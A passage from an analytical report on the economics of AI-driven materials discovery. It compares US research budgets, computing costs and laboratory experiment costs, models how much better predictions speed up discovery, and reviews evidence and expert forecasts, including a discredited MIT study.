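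| NSF, artificial intelligence | Fiscal 2027 (request) | $655 million | NSF |
| **Laboratories** | | | |
| Department of Energy, user facilities | Fiscal 2026 | $1.41 billion | Department of Energy |
| Department of Energy, materials sciences and engineering | Fiscal 2026 | $466 million | Department of Energy |
| Part of the $466 million for discovery, design and synthesis | Fiscal 2026 | $79 million | Department of Energy |
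| NSF, mathematical and physical sciences | Fiscal 2026 (estimate) | $1.32 billion | White House |
| NSF, advanced materials and manufacturing | Fiscal 2027 (request) | $176 million | NSF |

The public budget lines are all American, and some overlap. NSF's AI funding supports some scientific work, and materials scientists also use the Department of Energy's supercomputers.

The department spends about 15 times as much on X-ray and neutron facilities as on its discovery, design and synthesis budget line. That ratio overstates the gap between spending on measuring materials and spending on making them, because chemists and biologists also use the facilities, and the department's other materials programmes pay for some synthesis. Even so, the US government spends far more on the instruments that examine samples than on research into how to make them.

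The table does not list the AI spending that serves science, because the companies' spending plans do not separate it. If, for illustration, 1% of the four cloud companies' investment served science and 1% of that served materials research, materials research would get $73 million, about what the Department of Energy spends on discovering and making new materials. Nobody has published the real shares.

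The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded LLM developers together probably used less than half. The rest ran other companies' services and models.

### What else the ratio leaves out

Computers also wear out sooner than most laboratory equipment. Alphabet said that 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% to data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the data centres last 20 years on average, $100 of this investment loses about $12.60 in value a year. A laboratory instrument that lasts 24 years loses about $4.20 a year per $100 spent. A laboratory could therefore maintain equipment of the same total value by spending a third as much each year. Synchrotrons also run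 for decades, and most of the Department of Energy's facilities budget pays to operate machines built with earlier budgets.

The comparison also leaves out industrial laboratories. Maini (2026), in *Periodic Labs*, puts the world's corporate spending on research and development at nearly $1.3 trillion in 2024, more than the five technology companies plan to invest in 2026. Much of that goes to software, drugs and cars. The share for new materials is unknown, but even a few per cent would be many times the federal materials budget.

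Counting equipment makers' sales as laboratory spending would cause the opposite error, making research laboratories look much better equipped than they are. Applied Materials, a US company that makes deposition machines and other chipmaking tools, reported sales of about $27 billion for fiscal 2024, more than ten times the Basic Energy Sciences budget. Nearly all of its machines go to chip factories.

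Private and public investors also expect different returns. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cloud business could have a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years. Four of the five companies invested more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in, so they are relying on that kind of growth. The Department of Energy pays for basic research that any company can use, and a new material may take about 18 years to reach its first customer. Amazon would be unlikely to spend the money from a cancelled data centre on a synchrotron. A research agency or a materials company does choose between computing and experiments, so it needs to know what a little more of each would cost and achieve.

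### One candidate against one experiment

Material Discovery Bench tests how well LLMs find heat-conducting insulators. The company Discovered Materials reports that each run took 30 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that an LLM reads and writes. At an assumed average of $2 per million tokens, a run costs $60–200. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found four materials per run, so each cost $15–50. The company says a deposition experiment costs hundreds of dollars, and the illustrative CVD laboratory described earlier spent $400 per deposition run.

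| Item | Cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate from an LLM | $15–50 | 30–100 million tokens for four materials, at $2 per million |
| One CVD run | $400 | The illustrative laboratory |
| One XRD scan and two hours of a specialist's time | $116 | The illustrative measurement costs |
| Thirty CVD runs, each with a scan and a specialist | $15,480 | 30 × ($400 + $116) |

One experiment, including measurement, costs 10 to 34 times as much as finding one candidate with an LLM, and a full search for a recipe costs 310 to 1,030 times as much. If the LLM were free, finding a candidate and testing it once would cost only 3–9% less. Even at $20 per million tokens, a candidate would cost $150–500, no more than one experiment.

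The token price of a candidate leaves out the cost of the simulations that check each material, which run on separate computers. More importantly, most of the candidates were useless to a laboratory. At four materials a run, GPT-5.6 Sol's 80 graded materials represent about 20 runs, or $1,200–4,000. Only one of the 80 came with a recipe that the grader found plausible, so the full $1,200–4,000 is the price of one idea a specialist would try. Because this estimate is based on a single success, it could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

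At the same prices, avoiding one CVD run and its measurement saves $516, which buys 258 million tokens, enough for two to eight runs of the benchmark. This is also a reason to spend more on LLMs, as long as they can recognise bad experiments. The evidence that they can is mixed, since GPT-5.6 Sol compared powder recipes mostly by favouring the hotter one, a rule that a laboratory can apply without paying for an LLM.

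Powder synthesis changes the comparison because each attempt is cheaper. Prein and colleagues made and analysed 24 samples in three days. If two people did the work at $400 a day each, labour cost $100 a sample. An LLM's candidate would then cost 15–50% as much as an attempt to make it, and a chemist could instead take a candidate from GNoME's list for free. Paying for an LLM to generate more candidates would make little sense here unless they were clearly better than those already in the databases.

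*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that the cost of checking an idea physically varies greatly between sciences, and that some materials experiments need ingredients that are scarce in nature. It adds that people who use AI as a tool judge which experiments are worth the money. An AI system that plans its own research would have to make that judgement itself, or it could propose experiments that are sound in theory but impractical in a laboratory. Material Discovery Bench shows how this can happen, because its published criteria for a successful candidate cover the candidate's properties but set no limit on the cost of making it.

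### Companies that pay for both

Some investors now fund models and laboratories in the same company. Periodic Labs, the developer of the Neon model for XRD patterns, raised $300 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $1.3 billion. In March 2026 it was reportedly negotiating for another $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion, but by June Maini had found no confirmation that it had closed the deal. Lila Sciences has raised $550.7 million, including $200 million in March 2025 and $350 million that October. Radical AI, the alloy company, raised $55 million in July 2025 and later won a US Air Force contract to look for alloys for hypersonic flight.

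Together the three companies have raised about $906 million, nearly twice the Department of Energy's materials research budget for 2026. But they will spend the money over several years, and Lila also works on biology and chemistry.

None of the three has published how much it spends on equipment and how much on computing. *Investing in Periodic Labs* (Midha, 2025), an announcement from the firm that led Periodic's first round, describes AI models, simulations and robots that mix and heat powders, but gives no breakdown of spending. Periodic seems to spend a small share of its money on furnaces. The founders started with powder synthesis partly because it is cheap to automate, and Maini reports that Ekin Dogus Cubuk compared the skill the robots need to that of airport coffee-making robots. Training a model as large as Neon also takes a great deal of computing. Salaries for researchers who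 understand both AI and solid-state physics are probably another large cost, since several well-funded companies compete to hire them.

$300 million would run 150 laboratories like the illustrative CVD one for ten years. If each developed recipes for five materials a year, together they would produce 750 a year. Periodic's investors are betting that a model trained on data from one good laboratory will be worth more than that. Midha writes that the speed of human-led experiments has been the bottleneck and that Periodic removes it. Midha's firm profits if customers believe this, and it doesn't match the experience of Periodic's own scientists, who soon had more data than they could interpret.

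Maini identifies two risks for Periodic. The first is that an autonomous laboratory is expensive to run, and several years without a clear discovery would make each new round of investment harder to justify, particularly as the company's stated goal is a high-temperature superconductor. The second is that a model trained on superconductors may be of little help with a customer's magnets or alloys. Periodic would then need separate data for each kind of material, and its laboratory costs would rise with every new customer.

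### The Genesis Mission and other public programmes

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) announced nearly 300 projects in July. Penn State, which leads three of them, links the programme to $293 million in funding. On 8 October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects.

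The announcement does not divide the $159 million between equipment and computing, but the project descriptions give some indication. One project will build a digital copy of a fusion device, another will combine AI with calculations in particle physics, and others will develop software to design enzymes and radiation-resistant chips. The project closest to materials chemistry will use AI to design molecules that extract rare-earth elements. The University of California San Diego plans to collect new data to enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold. Most of these descriptions are about models and simulations, and none mentions furnaces or reactors for making new solids.

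SLAC will lead a separate Genesis project that connects AI reasoning directly to experiments on catalysts, and will be a partner in eight others, in fields including quantum materials (SLAC, 2026). NSF also plans to support autonomous experiments and very large scientific datasets as part of the mission.

Software can be a good investment where equipment already exists, because it can add to that equipment's capacity. The Department of Energy reports that a machine-learning program now tunes the beam of SLAC's X-ray laser in 15–20 minutes, a job that took operators hours, and improves one measure of beam quality twofold. If tuning by hand took three hours a day, cutting it to 18 minutes would free 2.7 hours, or 11% of the day, for experiments.

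While the Genesis Mission grows, the administration has asked Congress to cut ordinary research. Its request for fiscal 2027 would reduce the department's materials research by 37%, to $293 million, and the discovery, design and synthesis line by 55%, to $35 million. Research on new ways to study materials with X-rays, neutrons and electrons would fall by 75%. The user facilities would get 3% more, and the computing programme would lose only 1%. The American Institute of Physics also contrasts the computing and materials figures in its review of the request. The computing research budget was 2.4 times the materials budget in 2026 and would be 3.8 times as large under the request.

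NSF would fare worse. The Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026) lists $8.75 billion for the agency in 2026 and a request for $3.96 billion. Funding for the directorate that includes materials research would fall by 61%, to $515 million. Congress can reject these cuts. If it accepted them, the facilities would stay open, but many of the scientists who make samples to measure there would lose their funding.

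In 2023 the Canadian government awarded the University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium C$199.5 million over seven years, about C$28.5 million a year, to develop self-driving laboratories for materials and molecules.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that governments should pay for computing, data and automated laboratories as shared facilities, like telescopes and synchrotrons, so that each university does not have to buy its own mixture of commercial services. Sharing makes sense for equipment that one group would leave idle, and one robotic laboratory could record failed experiments for everyone under the same conditions. It works less well for projects with different chemistries, which often cannot use the same furnace line or CVD reactor. Researchers could also have to queue for a shared laboratory, as they do for a synchrotron.

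### What more money could buy soon

A laboratory that wants more computing can rent it immediately. The companies that supply it face delays. Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and Meta will not start leasing its new data centres in Texas and Louisiana until 2028 and 2029. But a research group that needs a few hundred million tokens uses so little of the total capacity that these delays hardly affect it.

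Large instruments take years to build. Congress gave $52 million in each of 2025 and 2026 to the Second Target Station, a new neutron source at Oak Ridge, and the administration wants another $80 million for 2027. It also wants to defer money for new experimental tools at Brookhaven's synchrotron. Smaller projects are quicker, but the University of Liverpool's mobile robot took about two years.

Buying equipment is also the smaller part of the cost. The illustrative CVD laboratory spends $2 million over ten years, and a one-off grant for the reactor would cover only a quarter of that. The 150 reactors in the Periodic example would need 150 technicians, and few people have experience with unusual precursors. An inexperienced operator can waste many runs before learning how a particular reactor behaves.

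The quickest way to add capacity is to run existing equipment for longer. A second technician and another $50,000 for gases and repairs would add 500 runs a year on the same reactor for a total of $150,000, or $300 a run instead of $400. The reactor would wear out sooner, but the laboratory would not have to wait for a new one or find space for it. Carbon Copilot and the glovebox A-Lab both left much of their capacity unused, so faster measurement or better planning would have helped them more than another reactor or furnace.

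Trained people take the longest to supply. A doctorate usually takes five years or more, so a student who starts now will be an independent chemist in the early 2030s. NSF's funding for graduate fellowships fell from $433 million in 2025 to $285 million in 2026, and the administration has asked for $246.5 million for 2027. The Department of Energy, by contrast, has announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship programme (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). But funding for fundamental research in the department's Office of Science had already fallen by 5% over three years before the latest request, according to the Association of American Universities.

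Meanwhile, demand for experiments is growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 80,150 publications on AI in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, and finds that in several fields AI can propose more than scientists can feasibly test. The Department of Energy's materials research budget fell by 8% between fiscal 2025 and 2026.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), which draws on work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, concludes that if AI could do all the reasoning, coding and analysis in science, the harder constraints would be choosing what to study, getting physical evidence and validating results. That assumption about AI does not yet hold for recipes for new solids. A funder who accepts the argument has more reason to spend on technicians, furnaces and careful measurement as models improve, because ideas become cheaper and laboratory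 work makes up a larger share of the cost.

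## How much faster the whole process gets when one step speeds up

A laboratory that speeds up one step needs to know how much faster the whole process gets. The three common ways to calculate this can give very different answers for the same improvement in AI.

### When the rest of the work stays the same

The simplest is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

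**speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]**

Suppose a chemist spends 30% of a project reading, planning and analysing data, and 70% at the bench. If AI made the 30% ten times as fast, the whole project would run about 1.37 times as fast. If AI did the 30% instantly, the project would still run only 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast. A tenfold speedup is possible only if AI takes over at least 90% of the work.

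In the electrolyte project, computing took 80 hours out of about nine months, or 1.2% of the time, so instant computing would have made the project about 1.2% faster. Learned potentials had already provided most of the possible gain, because running DFT on all 32.6 million candidates was infeasible.

Amdahl's law applies to steps that run one after another. When steps run side by side, a bottleneck such as the furnaces in the glovebox A-Lab limits the output, and speeding up the other steps does not increase it.

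### Tasks that cannot replace one another

Economists use a more general formula, which allows more of one task to make up partly for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply it to the whole US economy. In a simplified form it is

**Y = (a₁Y₁ʳ + a₂Y₂ʳ + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ**

Y is total output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, and the weights a₁, a₂ and so on add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes *r* negative. An infinite amount of one task then removes only that task's term, and the remaining tasks still limit output. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

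If AI supplied unlimited planning and analysis, which have a weight of 30%, and the amount of bench work stayed the same, output would rise 1.43-fold at σ = 0.5, the same gain as in Amdahl's law. It would rise 1.13-fold at σ = 0.25 and 4.2-fold at σ = 0.8. The gain therefore depends on how far planning and analysis can replace bench work, which σ measures and the formula takes as given.

The same calculation applies to a whole economy. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, report an estimate by Charles Jones that automating all cognitive work, about a third of US output, would raise total output by only 50%, since 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

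Jones and Tonetti find that past growth came mainly from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. They calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, productivity growth in the US private business sector up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They call these numbers preliminary, and they identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they describe as heroic.

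In the model, automating a task helps most when the machine doing it keeps improving. In materials work, faster computers do not shorten the hours a powder needs in the furnace.

### When better predictions remove experiments

Both calculations treat the experiments as a fixed amount of work, but a good prediction can make some of them unnecessary. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl modelled this for fields such as drugs and materials in *Superhuman Science* (2022) and *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023).

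In the 2023 model, a predictive tool gives each candidate a probability of success, and the laboratory tests candidates from most to least likely to succeed. It stops at the first success, or when the next candidate's probability of success is lower than the cost of a test divided by the value of a success. If a test costs 2% of the value of a success, any candidate with at least a 2% chance is worth testing.

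If the chances are q₁, q₂ and so on, the probability that the first *n* tests all fail is

**S(n) = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)**

The probability of finding a success in a list of *n* candidates is 1 − S(n), and the average number of tests is 1 + S(1) + … + S(n − 1). The table applies these formulas to invented figures for two rankings, each with four candidates worth testing. Each test takes seven days at the bench, plus three days of planning if people do it, the same 30:70 split as before.

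| | Old ranking | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of the four candidates | 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% | 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% |
| Probability that the list gives a success | 13% | 52% |
| Average tests per list | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Tests per success, over many such lists | 28 | 5.3 |
| Days per success, people planning | 282 | 53 |
| Days per success, instant planning | 197 | 37 |

Instant planning alone cuts the time per success from 282 days to 197, the 1.43-fold gain that Amdahl's law predicts. Adding the better ranking cuts it to 37 days, 7.6 times as fast as the original process, because the laboratory then needs 5.3 experiments per success instead of 28. The experiments themselves take as long as before.

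The better ranking also makes laboratory capacity more valuable. If a test costs 2% of the value of a success, its average return rises from 3.6% of that value with the old ranking, less than twice the cost, to 18.9% with the better one, more than nine times the cost. Good predictions can therefore justify buying more furnaces. Agrawal and colleagues call prediction and testing complements and warn that the gains from AI may not appear without significant investment in testing capacity.

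In the model, better predictions can either reduce or increase the amount of testing. If a tool gave the first candidate a 90% chance of success and every other candidate less than 2%, the laboratory would run one test and stop. If it found 20 candidates with chances above 2%, the laboratory might run many more tests than before.

When payoffs differ, the model ranks an unlikely candidate with a large payoff ahead of a likelier one with the same expected value, because an early success ends the search. A laboratory may also test an unlikely candidate because the result, like the A-Lab's recorded failures, would improve its predictions for later projects.

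### When the larger gain disappears

The 7.6-fold gain depends on the predictions being right. If a tool predicted the better chances but the true ones stayed at 2–5%, the laboratory would still need about 28 tests per success, and the speedup would fall back to 1.43. The overconfident synthesisability models show that this is a real risk.

The gain over a skilled chemist may also be small. In the one comparison with human researchers in Adesiji and colleagues' collection, the saving was 1.3-fold. Combining that saving with instant planning would give a speedup of 1.3/0.7, or about 1.9.

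Ranking candidates by usefulness does not improve the recipes for making them. If only one attempt in five yields its target, choosing more useful targets will not raise that rate. For the thin-film insulators, knowing a candidate's properties perfectly would help very little until someone found a way to grow it.

The model also assumes that a positive test is conclusive, but the dispute over the A-Lab shows that this is not always true. If a laboratory wrongly counts 5% of its failures as successes, 100 tests with the old ranking give about 3.6 real successes and 4.8 false ones, so most of the announced discoveries are wrong. With the better ranking, 100 tests give about 19 real successes and four false ones. A better ranking makes each positive result more credible, but someone still has to identify the false ones.

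Slow tests also reduce the gain. If each test were an 83-day battery lifetime test, working through the better list one candidate at a time would take the laboratory 229 days on average. Testing all four cells at once would take 83 days, but the laboratory would lose the chance to stop after an early success. Agrawal and colleagues describe two arrangements that tend to persist, slow tests run in parallel and fast tests run in sequence. Faster tests help a laboratory more when it works in sequence, because each result can change the next choice. Agrawal and colleagues see autonomous laboratories as a way to move from the first arrangement to the second, but warn that science may get stuck in the first without public investment.

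Amdahl's law also applies to the path from laboratory to market. If finding a material takes three of the roughly 18 years before its first sale, a 7.6-fold faster search would save 2.6 years and make the whole path only 1.17 times as fast. The saving would be larger if the better predictions also avoided failed pilot-plant trials, since the model works for any expensive test.

### The discredited trial and what replaces it

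For a few months, economists seemed to have a direct measurement of this effect. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper about 1,018 scientists in the research laboratory of a large US company. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), the company introduced an AI tool for materials discovery in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and increased product innovation by 17%.

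Random assignment would have made the 44% figure much stronger evidence than a comparison of users with non-users, which is partly why people cited it so widely. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had thanked, said that nobody should rely on its findings. The 44% figure is therefore not evidence even for the weaker claim that AI probably helps somewhat.

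The largest sound dataset covers science in general. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to find papers that had used AI. Across 41.3 million papers, scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who do not and receive 4.85 times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Physics World lists materials science among the six fields covered. The papers date from 1980 to 2025, so much of the AI is older machine learning. The difference may also arise because the most productive scientists are more likely to adopt AI.

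In the same data, AI use was also associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics that scientists study and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another. If AI draws materials researchers towards well-documented compounds, they could publish more papers without a similar rise in unfamiliar materials.

Studies of LLMs specifically have a similar weakness. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reviews work by Kusumegi and colleagues on 2.1 million preprints, in which authors who seemed to adopt AI increased their output by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive. The researchers dated each author's adoption from the first paper that a detector flagged as AI-assisted. But people who write more papers have more chances to be flagged. If a detector wrongly flagged 10% of papers, an author with ten papers would have a 65% chance of being flagged at least once, and an author with two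 papers a 19% chance. The researchers' own simulations produced similar increases even when LLMs had no effect.

Quality measures also need careful reading. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI are 16 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field for combining earlier knowledge in unusual ways, but only five points more likely to introduce new terms. The first result may partly reflect the use of AI itself, since a chemistry paper that uses AI already combines two fields.

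Counts of new crystals are closer to what materials discovery produces, and they show no acceleration. The Cambridge Structural Database collects organic and metal–organic crystal structures. CCDC's *CSD Publication Year Statistics* (2026) lists 31,950 structures published in 2005 and 55,285 in 2015, a rise of 73%. The annual count then rose only 4% between 2017 and 2024, from 59,633 to 61,927. The 2025 count of 58,600 was still incomplete.

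New entries for inorganic crystals have not surged either. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database grew by about 1,900 entries a month between October 2024 and March 2025, according to figures from FIZ Karlsruhe, and by about 1,300 a month over the next year. But many entries are not new compounds, so these counts are a poor guide to discovery over such short periods.

They are also too broad to reveal the effect of LLM agents, which few researchers were using yet. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) counts papers on AI scientists, LLM agents and autonomous discovery systems in chemistry and materials science. These made up about 0.01% of all publications in those fields through 2024 and 0.06% in 2025. Even if each of those projects had done the work of ten ordinary ones, the total would have risen by only about half a per cent. *Generative and multimodal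 AI for materials prediction and design* (2026) finds a steady rise in papers on AI for materials from 2020 to 2025, which shows growing interest in AI but not whether the methods work.

### Who expects what

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Agrawal and colleagues quote the forecast and note that chief executives raise money more easily when their timelines are short. Amodei argued that slow experiments would hold back even a very capable AI at first, but that it would get around many of them by designing better ones. He expects prediction and good choices to remove most of the work held fixed in Amdahl's law.

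The tenfold speedup Amodei forecasts would shorten the path from concept to market from 18 years to 1.8. One 10,000-hour ageing test, like the one on perovskite cells in California, takes 14 months of that, so the forecast would be very hard to meet for materials that must last for decades. It would be easier to meet for a catalyst that a chemist can test in a day. Amodei was writing about biology, and about AI more powerful than the models of 2024, so the flat counts of crystals up to 2025 do not refute him. But in experiments on solids so far, the savings have been much smaller than tenfold wherever researchers compared AI with skilled people.

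Daron Acemoglu expects much less, estimating in 2024 that AI would raise total US output by at most 0.9% over ten years. He left out any effect on the process of science because he thought large advances of that kind unlikely within the decade. That omission is harder to defend now that LLM agents have planned and run experiments at Berkeley, but the evidence above is not enough to tell whether they have changed the rate of discovery.

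Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, the founders of Periodic Labs, expect large gains only for AI that learns from its own experiments. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, they say that LLMs became good at mathematics and programming because software can check the answers during training. Their laboratory is meant to provide a similar check for physics and chemistry. Fedus says that published data, besides lacking failed experiments, are noisy, and that a model that cannot run experiments cannot test its own ideas. One of the company's engineers found that reported values for a single property spanned many orders of magnitude.

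Cubuk also argues that more training data improves models even on tasks unlike those they trained on, but sometimes so slowly that reaching the goal could take centuries. The thin-film benchmark fits this view, since leading LLMs without laboratory training wrote almost no plausible recipes. XRD analysis fits it less well, because GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on simulated patterns without new laboratory data. Evidently, LLMs need experiments to fill some gaps in their knowledge but only better tools to fill others.

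The founders also set themselves a test that is hard to fake. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts at ordinary pressure is about 135 kelvin, and Cubuk says that beating it would show they are doing well. They chose superconductors partly because the critical temperature depends more on the crystal itself than on its defects, which simulations handle badly. The goal therefore suits their method, and reaching it would be weaker evidence that the method works for materials such as structural alloys, whose strength depends heavily on how the factory processes them. The XRD model Neon is a step towards the goal but does not meet it.

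Heather Kulik, a chemical engineer at MIT, is sceptical of the hype around AI but still sees value in the method. Her group used AI to design polymers and had to persuade its laboratory partners to make them. According to Latent Space's *Why There Is No "AlphaFold for Materials"* (2026), one turned out four times as tough because some of its building blocks broke in a way the chemists had not expected. The search model predicts such successes when a tool highly ranks a candidate that people would have passed over, but one success is not enough to estimate a hit rate.

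Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Kulik argues that materials have no equivalent because their chemical bonds are far more varied than the 20 amino acids in proteins, and because most of the training data come from approximate calculations, according to Latent Space's summary. Her group has also found papers whose stated values disagree with their own graphs, which supports Fedus's complaint about published data. Learned potentials have improved, but the standard test measures their agreement with DFT, not with experiment, so her central objection still holds.

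LLMs may also come to pass another of her tests. Whenever a new LLM comes out, she asks it for a ligand, a molecule that binds to a metal, with exactly 22 non-hydrogen atoms. As of March 2026, none had managed it, although any expert could do it in a second. An LLM that can run chemistry software could count the atoms and correct its answer, much as LLMs with tools now check crystal structures. The failure is evidence about LLMs working without tools, and most systems in this field no longer work that way.

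Other sceptics stress that a material's properties depend on how it was made as well as on what it contains. A cell makes proteins in essentially one way, but two furnaces can turn the same powders into different products, and defects and surfaces can matter more than the ideal crystal. The failed transfer of CVD recipes between reactors and the Johns Hopkins group's inconsistent repeats both support this. The argument applies to a single model that predicts everything from a formula, but it is weaker against an LLM that works with one laboratory's records, because the equipment and its quirks stay the same.

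AutoDFT, DREAMS and the agents that improved a functional show that agents can add much to existing software for automating calculations. Some computational physicists doubted this in 2025, when they typically used chatbots for short scripts. They had a stronger case when they said that a calculated number is of little use until someone can tell whether to trust it. An agent can now do part of that checking, but only an experiment can show whether the approximations behind the calculation were good enough.
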